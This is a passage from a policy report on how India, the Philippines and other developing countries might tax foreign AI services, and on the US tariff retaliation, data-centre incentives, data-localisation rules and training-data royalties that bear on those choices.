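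The protocol's ranking of taxing claims might protect countries that export services. For the general category of services, the country where people physically do the work appears to have the first claim. If only one country could tax as the source, work done in Bengaluru for a German client might count as arising in India, leaving Germany with no claim. India could still tax AI services, because they would come under separate rules based on consumers and users. This arrangement would suit India and the Philippines, but exporters shouldn't rely on it because it would stop African countries from taxing consultants who work for them from abroad, which is one of the protocol's main purposes.

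### The dispute over the economic cost

The Oxford Economics study estimates what would happen if developing countries widely adopted Article 12AA. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that would pay the tax, commissioned and funded the study, though Oxford Economics says it had full editorial control.

In the study's main scenario, developing countries tax imported services at 15 percent or more where no treaty limits the tax. Revised treaties cap it at 3 percent for suppliers in rich countries and 10 percent for suppliers in other developing countries. Oxford Economics starts from Liu and colleagues' estimate that trade in technical services falls 1 percent for each percentage point of tax. It then uses a model of world trade to estimate the effects on investment and GDP, and assumes that tax revenue falls roughly in line with GDP.

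Developing countries' exports of technical and professional services fall by 4.2 percent in the model, and their imports by 4.1 percent. Trade in these services between developing countries falls by 8.5 percent. GDP outside oil and mining falls by 0.08 percent. For the 43 developing economies in the revenue estimate, the annual changes are:

| Source of the change | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|
| Higher withholding tax | +$7,011 million |
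| Changes in services trade, including tax credits | −$270 million |
| Lower GDP | −$6,983 million |
| **Net result** | **About −$241 million** |

The net loss is a small difference between two large estimates. If the revenue lost through lower GDP were 4 percent smaller, the countries would gain overall. In the model, Brazil loses $653 million, while the other 42 economies together gain about $412 million. Thailand gains $563 million and Nigeria $207 million. But when Oxford Economics adds effects from changes to permanent-establishment rules, the total loss rises to about $6.9 billion. Because the results are so sensitive to the assumptions, the study is weak evidence that developing countries would lose revenue, though it does show that gross withholding revenue could greatly overstate their gain.

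Tax Justice Network's *Serious flaws in the ICC's report on cross-border services* (2026) calls the study's results "meaningless at best" and says that Canada and several EU members praised the study during the negotiations. The network, which campaigns for the UN treaty, relies partly on Liu and colleagues' imprecise estimates for countries' total payments. Its *Tax experts slam ICC for shameless facts for hire report* also argues that Article 12AA could not plausibly deter foreign investment, and that the tax might even encourage companies to open local offices.

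The tax could have that effect, because a company with a local office would pay tax on its profit instead of its revenue. But Oxford Economics describes a plausible way for the tax to deter investment. A foreign-owned factory that buys engineering or management services from its parent would pay more for them, which would make the factory less profitable. Investment accounts for only a small part of the forecast loss in output, since the model produces about 84 percent of the fall with the trade effects alone. But leaving out the investment effects would turn the small net revenue loss into a gain.

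The study also doesn't show how much India's software exporters would lose. Its trade data cover professional and financial services, and appear to leave out computer services. And it assumes that rich countries would not introduce their own withholding taxes on imported services, though those taxes are what Indian exporters have most reason to fear.

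## How can the United States and the AI companies respond?

Because so many AI companies are American, a poorer state that taxes foreign AI has to deal with the US government as well as the companies. *Tariffs by Another Name* (Cole 2026) explains why the US government cares about taxes that raise so little. The United States is the world's largest exporter of services, which now make up 36 percent of its exports. Cole, an economist at the Tax Foundation, thinks the country has a stronger interest in fighting discriminatory taxes on services than in pursuing tariffs. In practice, the US government has threatened tariffs to fight these taxes.

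### Section 301

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate another government's policies. If USTR finds that a policy is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens US commerce, it can put tariffs on that country's goods. Commerce here includes services and investment, according to the Chinese business journalist 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*. The tariffs can apply to goods unrelated to the complaint, so USTR can tax a country's wine in response to its tax on software.

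In 2019 USTR found that France's digital services tax unfairly targeted US companies, and proposed tariffs of up to 100 percent on French imports, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *A&M Tax Policy Insights* (2026). It then investigated taxes in the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, Austria, India and Türkiye. USTR approved tariffs in all these cases but suspended them before collecting any, and dropped them in late 2021 after the countries joined the OECD tax deal.

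That truce depended on Pillar One, which US Treasury officials declared "dead" in February 2026. A year earlier, President Trump had told USTR to consider reopening the cases against Türkiye and the five European countries, and to add Canada, according to VATupdate's *US initiates review of other countries’ imposition of Digital Services Taxes* (2025). In June 2026 he threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine and champagne unless France repealed its digital services tax. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports a similar threat against any EU country planning a new one. In July he announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU over fines on US technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026).

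### Tariff powers after the Supreme Court ruling

Trump imposed many of his 2025 tariffs under an emergency powers act that required no investigation. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorize broad tariffs, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. Other powers remain:

| Power | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
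| Emergency powers act | A declared emergency | No longer a basis for tariffs |
| Section 122 of the Trade Act | A balance-of-payments problem; up to 15% for 150 days unless Congress extends it | Used for a 10% global tariff that ran out in July |
| Section 232 of a 1962 trade law | A finding that imports of a product threaten national security | In use, but a poor fit for a dispute about tax |
| Section 301 | An investigation and a finding against a country's policy | In use, with no fixed limit on the rate |

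The United States now uses Section 301 for much of what it used the emergency tariffs to do. Since 24 July 2026 it has charged 10 to 12.5 percent on goods from dozens of countries, saying that those countries fail to keep out products of forced labour. In November USTR (2026) announced findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity and proposed further tariffs. India is one of the 14, according to The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026).

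The ruling has mainly slowed retaliation. The investigation into manufacturing capacity took eight months, whereas Trump could announce an emergency tariff within days. A country that adopts a digital tax today would probably get some warning, but the eventual tariff could be just as high.

### The clause on digital taxes

The United States has also asked its trading partners to rule out such taxes in advance. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) sets out the relevant clause from nine Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, a type of trade deal that the Trump administration introduced in 2025. Eight are with developing countries: Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Malaysia. The ninth is with Taiwan. Under nearly identical clauses, each partner "shall not impose digital services taxes, or similar taxes, that discriminate"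 against US companies "in law or in fact".

Jordan has since signed a tenth agreement. It bars discrimination against US digital services, according to *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) by CCIA, an association of technology companies.

The agreements do not define discrimination. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions* asks whether a tax's effect or its intent would count, and whether a legitimate purpose could excuse it. No tribunal has answered these questions. A reasonable guess at how different taxes on AI would fare is as follows:

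| Tax | Likely position under the clause |
|---|---|
| VAT that local and foreign sellers both charge | Permitted |
| 3% on all AI sales by local and foreign companies of any size | Probably permitted, though the United States could object if US companies paid nearly all of it |
| 3% on groups with worldwide revenue above €750 million | Neutral in its wording, but open to challenge "in fact" |
| 3% on foreign companies only | Probably discriminates "in law" |

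The safest way for a signatory to tax AI revenue is therefore to tax its own start-ups too. Malaysia and Cambodia also promised not to impose value-added taxes that discriminate against US companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *How Do US-Asia Trade Agreements Affect DSTs, FDDEI and VAT?*. Those promises would still allow a tax like the Philippine VAT, which also applies to local sellers.

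The signatories get little protection in return for these promises. CCIA notes that most of the agreements leave the United States free to add tariffs "to remedy unfair trade practices". Bangladesh's agreement also lets the United States restore its April 2025 tariff if Bangladesh breaks a promise, but the Supreme Court has since removed the legal basis for that tariff.

### Canada, India and Malaysia

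Canada gave way fastest. Its 3 percent tax became law in June 2024 and applied to revenue from 2022, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax and said he would announce a new tariff within a week. Canada said on 29 June that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. A month later Trump still raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 percent, and in October he broke off talks again over a television advertisement.

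The United States put pressure on India more slowly, and less money was at stake. USTR ruled against India's 2 percent equalisation levy in January 2021, and in June approved a 25 percent tariff on about $119 million of Indian goods, which would have raised about $30 million a year. USTR suspended the tariff immediately and dropped the case after India joined the OECD deal on 8 October 2021, according to a notice listed in Justia's *Office of the United States Trade Representative 2021*. India kept the levy until August 2024, then ended its older tax on advertising on 1 April 2025, the day before Trump announced his worldwide tariffs.

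Repealing the levies did not protect India from those tariffs. Many Indian exports later faced rates of up to 50 percent, according to EY's *Reciprocal tariffs announced by US government in April 2025* (2026), partly because India was buying Russian oil. Digital taxes are only one of Washington's complaints, so a country that gives up its digital taxes may still face tariffs over the others.

Malaysia made its promise in an agreement it signed on 26 October 2025 in exchange for a 19 percent tariff, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. It later disowned the promise. In the agreement, Malaysia also agreed to stop requiring US social media and cloud companies to pay 6 percent of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund. On $10 million of cloud-based AI sales, that payment would be $600,000, twice what a 3 percent digital services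 tax would raise.

After the Supreme Court ruling, Malaysia faced only the 10 percent global tariff, which applied whether or not a country had signed an agreement. In March 2026 its trade minister called the agreement "null and void", according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). Malaysia had never ratified it. In August, CCIA still listed the agreement as concluded, so its status is disputed.

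Malaysia did not visibly suffer for this. Its rate under the July tariffs was 10 percent, lower than some of its neighbours'. But according to *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026), that rate depends on promised reforms on forced labour. Washington can therefore still use it to press for other concessions.

### What India and the Philippines have promised

India has not signed a binding promise on digital taxes. On 7 February 2026 it agreed with the United States on a framework for an interim trade deal, in which the two governments agreed to address discriminatory practices in digital trade. CCIA classes the framework as a preliminary text meant to shape later negotiations. Since India has already repealed both its levies, a clause like Malaysia's would not reduce its current revenue, but would make it harder to introduce a tax on AI later.

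The Philippines has made no public commitments. On 18 November 2026, Trump said in Manila that the two countries had concluded a trade deal, but he gave no details (Reuters, *Trump says US has concluded ‘very big trade deal’ with Philippines*, 2026). The Philippine government said it had signed nothing and described only an understanding on economic cooperation (Outlook India, *Trump Philippines Trade Deal*, 2026).

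A written deal would probably include the clause on digital taxes, because every agreement compared so far has one. Thailand may be next. It signed a joint statement on 17 November, and the full agreement is to follow once both sides have reviewed the legal text, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Thailand sign statement to eliminate tariffs on U.S. exports* (2026). The Philippines wants a tariff lower than its present 12.5 percent, and it would give up little by promising not to adopt a tax it does not have.

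### Twelve million dollars against seventeen billion

The Philippines would risk far more than it could gain from a digital services tax on AI. The United States ran a $12.8 billion goods trade deficit with the Philippines in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Chinese news report *菲律宾：没和美国签任何贸易文件* (王, 2026). Philippine exports to the United States must have been at least that large, which is an annual rate of $17 billion. India sold the United States about $87 billion of goods in 2024.

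| | Philippines | India |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue from a 3% tax on foreign AI | $12 million | $60 million |
| Annual goods exports to the United States | At least $17 billion | About $87 billion |
| Cost of one extra percentage point of US tariff | At least $170 million | About $870 million |

In both countries, one extra percentage point of tariff would cost about 14 times what the tax could raise. US importers pay the tariff and might pass most of it on to American shoppers. But if Philippine exporters had to cut their prices by even a tenth of the tariff, they would lose $17 million, more than the tax could raise. Those losses would fall on electronics factories and food producers, which gain nothing from taxing AI.

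These figures change the earlier result that a country can gain by taxing a foreign monopoly, because that result assumed the monopoly's government would do nothing. Cole argues more generally that any advantage from discriminatory taxes disappears once other countries reciprocate.

The comparison would be less lopsided if the United States kept its retaliation in proportion to the tax, as it did with India in 2021. A tariff designed to collect $12 million from the Philippines would be less than a tenth of a percentage point on its exports. The threats of 2025 and 2026 were much larger.

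### US proposals to tax outsourcing

Tariffs apply to goods, but India and the Philippines also sell services to the United States, so a US tax on outsourcing would hurt them more directly. In September 2025 Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio introduced the HIRE Act, which would charge US companies 25 percent on payments to foreigners for work that benefits American consumers. It would also stop companies from deducting those payments from their taxable profit. The bill was to apply from the start of 2026 but has not become law.

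A US client that deducts the $100 million call-centre payment at the 21 percent federal rate now pays $79 million after tax. Under the bill it would pay $125 million and deduct nothing, an increase of 58 percent. To keep the client's cost the same, the Manila company would have to cut its price by about $37 million, to $63 million, but its profit on the contract is only $10 million.

The proposed tax would also give American companies a reason to replace foreign workers with AI. A Chicago bank would owe the tax if it kept its Manila call centre, but not if it bought an AI service from a company in California. The bill's stated aim is to protect American jobs, but some clients would respond by buying American software. The Philippines would then lose those contracts even sooner, and it would still have no payment to tax because the clients would be paying another American company.

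Moreno's bill shows that Congress could impose charges on Indian and Philippine services, although it was not written as retaliation for digital taxes. The United States buys about $108 billion of India's software services a year. If trade did not fall, a 25 percent charge on that would raise $27 billion, or 450 times what India could raise from a 3 percent tax on AI.

### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

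A poorer state could in principle treat foreign AI as an import and charge customs duty on it. From 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) repeatedly agreed not to charge duties on anything sent electronically. They failed to renew this ban at their conference in Yaoundé in March 2026. Some members wanted to extend it by up to five years and others for a shorter period, according to Hebous and colleagues, and it lapsed at the end of the month.

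As of July, no country had introduced such a duty. Other agreements still bind many governments. Sixty-six WTO members have decided to apply a separate agreement on electronic commerce that includes a permanent ban, and 23 members have pledged not to charge one another duties. All nine reciprocal trade agreements rule out duties on digital trade and commit the partner to support a permanent ban at the WTO.

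The potential revenue is also a weak incentive. Hebous and colleagues cite estimates that duties on digital products that have replaced physical imports, such as books, music and games, would raise 0.01 to 0.33 percent of government revenue. The same share of Philippine national taxes would be about $7 million to $230 million a year.

The estimates do not cover most AI services, and it is unclear whether a duty on electronic transmissions would apply to them. Governments have never formally defined the term. It usually means software, films and similar content, while an answer from an AI model looks more like a service performed abroad. A 5 percent duty on the Philippines' $400 million of AI purchases would raise $20 million before any fall in sales, less than half the $48 million that VAT yields before credits. Transmissions do not pass through a customs post, so to value them the government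 would in practice have to ask the AI companies for their sales records, as it already does for VAT.

### Surcharges, fewer features and withdrawal

A company's simplest response to a tax is to add it to customers' bills. In March 2026, Meta announced new fees on advertising in countries with digital taxes, following Google and Amazon, according to a report that Hebous and colleagues cite.

Companies have also removed services from whole countries, though the best-known cases concern regulation and fees rather than taxes:

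| Company and country | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google in Spain | Closed Google News in December 2014 and reopened it in June 2022 | A law requiring payment to publishers |
| Meta in Canada | Began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in August 2023 | A law requiring payment to publishers |
| Twitch in South Korea | Closed its video-streaming business in February 2024 | High fees for network traffic |
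| OpenAI in Italy | Blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023 | An order from the privacy regulator |

Google and Meta gave up features that brought in little money but kept selling advertising in both countries. Twitch left South Korea because it lost money on each hour of video it delivered there. A tax on AI would be more likely to make a company leave if the tax exceeded what the company earned after running costs.

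A 3 percent tax would be far too small to make the invented AI company leave the Philippines. The company charges $20 a month for a subscription that costs $12 to serve. After the tax it would keep $19.40, so it would still make $7.40 a month from each Philippine subscriber. At that price, leaving would be more profitable than staying only if the tax were more than 40 percent. The cost of training the model doesn't affect this comparison, because the company has to pay it whether or not it sells in the Philippines.

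The company might still cut back in less visible ways, such as ending a cheap local plan or giving free users fewer answers. In India, where most users do not pay, such cuts could affect many more people than the tax itself.

Very small markets are at greater risk. Suppose a company sells $200,000 of AI a year in a country and earns a 15 percent margin, or $30,000. Hiring a local accountant to register and file returns could use up most of that, even at a low tax rate. Exempting companies with sales below a threshold would avoid this problem and lose little revenue.

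Downloadable models weaken AI companies' threat to leave. If OpenAI withdrew from the Philippines, a shop could switch to a host running the downloadable Kimi K3, and OpenAI would lose customers to a competitor. Businesses that depend on the best models would have fewer alternatives, particularly if all the leading US AI companies left together.

### Countries that kept their taxes

Several governments have kept their taxes despite years of US pressure. Hebous and colleagues list those of Austria, France, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Nepal as still in force in July 2026. Britain kept its tax when it made a trade deal with Trump in May 2025. Google, Amazon and Meta have stayed in the large European markets and charged their customers more.

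But these countries are a poor guide to what would happen to the Philippines. France belongs to the EU, which negotiates on trade as a bloc and can retaliate against US goods. France also collects enough from its tax to justify some risk. Türkiye is keeping its tax but cutting the rate.

Nepal is a closer comparison for poorer states. Its tax applies only to foreign companies, so it discriminates more openly than the French one, yet Trump's 2025 order on digital taxes did not name it. Nepal may have escaped attention because its market is tiny. The Philippines can't count on being overlooked while it is asking Washington for a lower tariff, and India has already faced one Section 301 case over a digital tax.

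## Does requiring local computing or local data create revenue?

A country that can't tax an AI company from a distance may try to bring part of the business into the country. It can offer companies incentives to build data centres, require them to store residents' data locally, or charge them for the writing, music and pictures they use to train models. A data centre gives the state a local company to tax, but that company earns very little of the profit from AI.

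### What a local operator earns

Foreign cloud and AI companies often run a data centre through a local subsidiary, which charges the parent company its costs plus a margin. Tax authorities usually accept this arrangement because the subsidiary takes little risk and doesn't own the AI models. Under the Indian Income Tax Department's *Safe harbour for eligible international transactions* (2026), officials accept the price that a data centre charges a foreign affiliate if the data centre's operating profit is at least 15 percent of its operating costs.

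With yearly costs of $200 million, the operator therefore reports a profit of $30 million and pays $7.5 million in tax at a 25 percent rate. India would collect the same amount whether the parent charged customers $400 million or $4 billion for the AI that runs on these computers.

The $30 million may not even be a normal return. Suppose the data centre draws 20 megawatts and consists of a $240 million building and $650 million of chips and other equipment that last five years. A profit of $30 million is about 7 percent of the average value of these assets over their lives. An independent Indian operator might insist on a higher return and so pay more tax.

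Debt can reduce the tax further. If the subsidiary borrowed $400 million from its parent at 7 percent, interest would take $28 million of the $30 million, and company tax would fall to $500,000. India could withhold tax on the interest, but its treaty with the United States generally caps the rate at 15 percent, which would recover only $4.2 million.

### Jobs, electricity and chips

A data centre of this size might employ 150 people. The table adds the tax on their pay and spending, a property tax and a duty on electricity, and then shows the effect of cheap power. It assumes average pay of $20,000, electricity use of 150 million kilowatt-hours a year and a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

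| Annual effect on public revenue | Without concessions | With cheap power |
|---|---|---|
| Company tax | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Income tax and GST from staff | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Property tax at 0.2% of the building's value | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Electricity duty at 10% | $1.5 million | Waived |
| Discount of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour | None | −$3.0 million |
| **Total** | **$9.9 million** | **$5.4 million** |

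On the assumptions used earlier, a call-centre company in Manila with the same $230 million of sales would bring in about $12.9 million of tax and employ nearly 11,000 people. Without concessions, the data centre would bring in nearly as much tax but support only about one-seventieth as many jobs.

Replacing the $2.2 billion that the Philippines collects directly from outsourcing would take about 220 such data centres, with a combined capacity of 4,400 megawatts. India's entire cloud data centre capacity is around 1,280 megawatts, according to *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau.

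Electricity sales add less than the full amount billed, because the power company must pay for fuel, power stations and transmission lines. If the state-owned utility sells power below cost, each new data centre adds to its losses. ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026), a news agency's account of a report by the broker ICICI Securities, also warns of delays in connecting data centres to the grid and forecasts that their water use will more than double by 2030.

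Most of the money spent on an AI data centre goes abroad. In the example, chips and other equipment account for $130 million of the $200 million in yearly costs, and much of that goes to Nvidia or another foreign chip designer. If all the equipment is imported, the country keeps only about $100 million in foreign currency from its $230 million of computing exports after paying for the equipment.

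Governments nevertheless compete for these projects. ANI reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committed a combined $80.5 billion to data centres in India. When Google announced its $15 billion project in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, the state of Andhra Pradesh reportedly offered incentives worth about ₹220 billion ($2.5 billion). A state that promises this much can take years to recover the money, particularly since the central government collects the company tax and shares only part of it with the states.

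A tax on equipment could raise more than company tax. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, taxes the computers inside them and collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Cities in Metro Manila can tax property, including machinery, at up to 3 percent of its assessed value each year, and can assess machinery at up to 80 percent of its market value. If the servers counted as machinery, the tax on $650 million of new equipment could reach $15.6 million, twice the company tax. The tax would not depend on the operator's reported profit or on a permanent establishment, although a high rate could lead operators to build their next data centre in another country.

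### India's tax holiday until 2047

India exempts foreign companies from tax on income from cloud services that they supply to the rest of the world through data centres in India. The exemption began in the tax year 2026–27 and lasts until 31 March 2047.

Parliament relaxed the terms within months. It passed an amendment on 10 August 2026, and the president approved it a week later, according to The New Indian Express' *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent* (2026). TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* and KPMG's *Bill introduced to amend the Income-tax Act, 2025* (2026) set out the changes:

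| Condition | Original law | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the foreign company | The government must name it | No longer required |
| Approval of the data centre | It must belong to an approved scheme, and the technology ministry must name it | It must meet conditions set in rules |
| Operator | An Indian company that owns the data centre | An Indian company that owns or leases it |
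| Foreign company's role in the data centre | It may not own or operate any of the infrastructure | Unchanged |
| Sales to users in India | All must go through an Indian reseller | Unchanged |

None of these conditions requires a minimum number of jobs or amount of investment. Nasscom, the industry association, had argued that the government should not use the exemption to impose unrelated conditions on investment, capacity or sourcing, according to ProKerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). Without such minimums, the tax holiday is easier to use, but the government has no way to reclaim the benefit if jobs don't appear.

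A foreign company that controlled servers in India might have had a permanent establishment there, and India could then have tried to tax part of its worldwide cloud profit. EY (2026) sees the tax holiday as resolving this uncertainty, which it does in the companies' favour. India has therefore brought the servers onto its territory but, in the same law, given up the main tax claim they might have supported.

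The loss may be small. A server without staff performs few of the functions to which the usual method attributes profit, and a company could often avoid the claim by renting capacity from an independent operator. Vasudevan, Bhardwaj and Manaktala (2026), in *Rewiring digital nexus*, say the new framework leaves several questions unresolved. One difficulty is the wording, which exempts income arising "by way of procuring data centre services". A company normally earns income from what it sells, not what it buys, so it isn't obvious how much of its income this phrase covers.

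The Indian reseller gives the tax authority a local company to deal with. *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, says that routing sales through a reseller gives foreign firms a clearer and more predictable tax presence. The reseller also has to charge GST, so the government no longer depends on a foreign seller to register for it.

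But a reseller needn't earn much profit. If all of the roughly $2 billion that India spends on foreign AI went through resellers that kept 4 percent of the price, their profit before other expenses would be $80 million. Company tax at 25 percent would then raise at most $20 million, a third of what a 3 percent tax on revenue would raise. The tax department's rule applies the 15 percent safe harbour to data centre services, although EY describes it as a margin for resellers.

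Whether the rule applies also depends on the type of data centre service. Mondaq reports that the draft covered services based on physical infrastructure and excluded data hosting, and the final rules mirrored the draft, according to KPMG's *India* (2026). An operator that does more than supply space, power and equipment may therefore have to justify its price in the usual way.

### Philippine incentives

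The Philippines could collect even less than India from the same data centre. A qualifying data centre can get the same tax holiday as an outsourcing company. When the holiday ends, it can choose a 20 percent tax on profit with extra deductions instead of the 5 percent tax on gross income. The extra deductions include the whole electricity bill a second time and an additional fifth of the depreciation on equipment.

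For the data centre with $30 million of profit, and assuming $40 million of gross income, national tax would be as follows:

| Treatment | Calculation | Annual tax |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company tax | 25% of $30 million | $7.5 million |
| Tax holiday | No income tax | Nothing |
| Tax on gross income | 5% of $40 million | $2 million |
| Extra deductions | $15 million for electricity and $26 million for equipment exceed the profit | Nothing |

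During the holiday, or if the company chooses the extra deductions, a local government can charge up to 2 percent of gross income in place of other local taxes, which would be at most $800,000. The incentives could cost a Metro Manila city more than they cost the national government, because the city would also give up its tax on the equipment.

The global minimum tax would not recover the money. In 2026 it exempts profit equal to 7.4 percent of the value of a group's buildings and equipment in the country. The exemption would be about $33 million on the average value of this data centre, which is more than its profit. A tax holiday is therefore worth more to a data centre than to a call centre, whose costs are mostly wages.

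Incentives alone may not attract the investment. In early 2024, before the present law, an adviser to the Philippine outsourcing association complained that there were no incentives for AI and that customs officials made it hard to import chips and data centre equipment (Tabile, *India AI crackdown expected to steer IT investment to PHL*). Faster customs clearance could cost the treasury much less than a tax holiday. An income tax exemption also wouldn't lower the price of Philippine electricity, which is high by Asian standards.

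### Requiring data to stay in the country

Localization rules could bring in local data centres without subsidies, because companies must comply to keep their customers. India's strictest well-known rule dates from April 2018, when the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, ordered payment companies to store their payment data only in India. It later explained that they could process a transaction abroad, but had to delete the foreign copy and bring the data back to India within one business day or 24 hours. If one party to a payment was abroad, the companies could also keep a copy there.

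In 2021 India's central bank barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from signing up new Indian customers because they had not complied with its local data rule. It lifted the bans once it was satisfied that they had. The rule was meant to give supervisors access to the data and imposed no tax.

India's general privacy law is more permissive. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. Rules from November 2025 also let the government require certain large users of personal data to keep specified kinds of data in India. Most companies' obligations were due to begin in May 2027.

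Localisation rules mostly govern where companies store data, but AI services earn their money from computing. An AI company can store an Indian bank's chats in Mumbai and still generate the model's answers in Singapore. In 2025, OpenAI began offering local storage to business customers in India. Even a rule that required computing in India would mainly create more work for data centre operators, which earn margins of 15 percent.

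No well-known case has found a permanent establishment because of a data-storage rule alone. The nearest Indian example is a 2018 ruling by the Authority for Advance Rulings, a body that decided tax questions for foreign companies. It held that Mastercard's Singapore affiliate had a permanent establishment in India, partly because of processing machines at the premises of Indian banks. But Mastercard installed these machines to run its network, not to comply with the storage rule. A company that only rents storage from an Indian firm has a much weaker connection to India.

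A state can get a taxable presence more directly by requiring a local branch. A 2022 Vietnamese decree let the government order some foreign internet companies to store data in Vietnam and open a branch or representative office there. A branch would usually be a permanent establishment, but its profit could still be close to zero if it only stored data and answered officials' inquiries.

Localization also makes computing more expensive for local firms. The security firm Leviathan estimated in 2015 that companies in many countries would pay 30 to 60 percent more for computing if they couldn't buy it abroad. Cloud companies have since built far more data centres, so the extra cost in India is probably lower now. It could still be high in a small country where only one company has spare AI chips.

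Even the low end of that range can reduce tax revenue. Suppose an Indian retailer has to pay $13 million for local computing that would cost $10 million abroad. Its profit falls by $3 million, so it pays $750,000 less company tax. If the Indian operator supplying the computing charges its costs plus 15 percent, it makes a profit of $1.7 million on the $13 million and pays about $420,000 in tax. The state loses roughly $330,000, and the retailer is $2.25 million worse off after tax.

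The wider costs are harder to measure. In 2014 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, estimated that data rules then planned or in force would reduce India's GDP by 0.1 percent, and that a local-data requirement covering the whole economy would reduce it by 0.8 percent. These estimates predate modern AI and came from an economic model, not from observing firms after a rule took effect. But 0.8 percent of India's GDP today is more than $30 billion a year, so even a much smaller loss would exceed anything the state is likely to collect from data centres.

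India and the Philippines have another reason to be cautious about localization: their outsourcing companies handle American and European customers' data, and would lose work if those customers' governments required the data to stay at home. NITI Aayog lists the growing emphasis on localization among the pressures on India's technology industry because it adds regulatory complexity. Some trade agreements forbid localization rules.

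Data rules can help a tax authority in one way, by giving officials access to payment records so they can compare what Indians paid an AI company with the sales the company reported for GST. But Indian banks already hold many of these records, and the government can demand them without requiring anyone to build a data centre.

### Royalties for training data

India is considering a charge on AI developers that would apply wherever their computers are. On 8 December 2025, the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees copyright, published a committee's proposal for a compulsory licence. Developers could train on all copyrighted works they had lawful access to, but would have to pay royalties, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*.

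The committee rejected two alternatives. Large technology companies wanted an exception that would let them train without paying, while creators preferred to negotiate their own licences, according to *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk. Under the committee's plan, copyright owners could not refuse to let their work be used for training. LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025) explains that a non-profit body would collect the royalties for its members and non-members.

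Developers would owe nothing until they launched a model commercially, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). They would then owe a royalty based on revenue, including for past training, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. The plan therefore resembles a digital services tax, except that the money goes to copyright owners. The title of Scaria's *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (2026) also raises the comparison to a tax.

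The choice of revenue base makes an enormous difference. At Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026, its worldwide revenue is about $68 billion a year, while the earlier crude calculation put Indian spending on its models at $2.4 billion. The committee proposed no rate, so suppose the royalty is 1 percent:

| Base | Anthropic's annual royalty | Share of its Indian revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in India | $24 million | 1% |
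| Worldwide revenue | $680 million | 28% |

A worldwide base, which the committee's paper appears to favour, would let India claim a payment even on the Chicago bank's purchase of AI. No other charge a poorer state could impose alone comes close. But a worldwide base would also give Anthropic a strong reason to leave India, because the company could escape a $680 million bill by giving up sales of $2.4 billion. If other countries copied the plan, a company could owe royalties on the same worldwide revenue many times over.

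Most of the money would not reach the Indian treasury. If half of the $680 million went to Indian copyright owners and they paid an average tax of 20 percent, the state would collect $68 million. The other half might go abroad, since international copyright treaties generally require India to treat foreign authors like its own. The foreign share could be more than half, because models train on a great deal of English text from the United States and Britain.

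The royalties would also fail to reach many of the workers whom AI replaces. The most useful data for automating a Manila call centre include recordings of its agents at work. The American client usually controls these recordings, and the agents have no copyright in how they handle customers.

Some objections come from copyright owners. In November 2026, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industries, told the Australian government that compulsory licensing would leave creators with a tiny fraction of the value of their work and that companies would stop negotiating voluntary licences. Both arguments apply to India's plan, but negotiations favour large publishers. A blogger in Kerala is unlikely to get a contract from OpenAI but might receive some money from a collecting body.

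The effect on new AI companies is also uncertain. Reddy (2026), in *Takshashila Policy Advisory*, says the proposal is meant to help start-ups compete as well as pay creators. A single licence would save a start-up from negotiating with thousands of owners. However, a start-up would owe a royalty on revenue even if it had never made a profit, and a large developer could pay it more easily.

The proposal has stalled. In December 2025 an official expected copyright law to change within three years, according to LexisNexis' *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025). Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports that the committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October.

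The Delhi High Court has ruled for the first time on whether training AI on copyrighted material infringes copyright, in a case the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the result a narrow escape for OpenAI. If the courts let developers train without permission, developers will have no reason to accept a licence until Parliament requires one.

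### Running models at home

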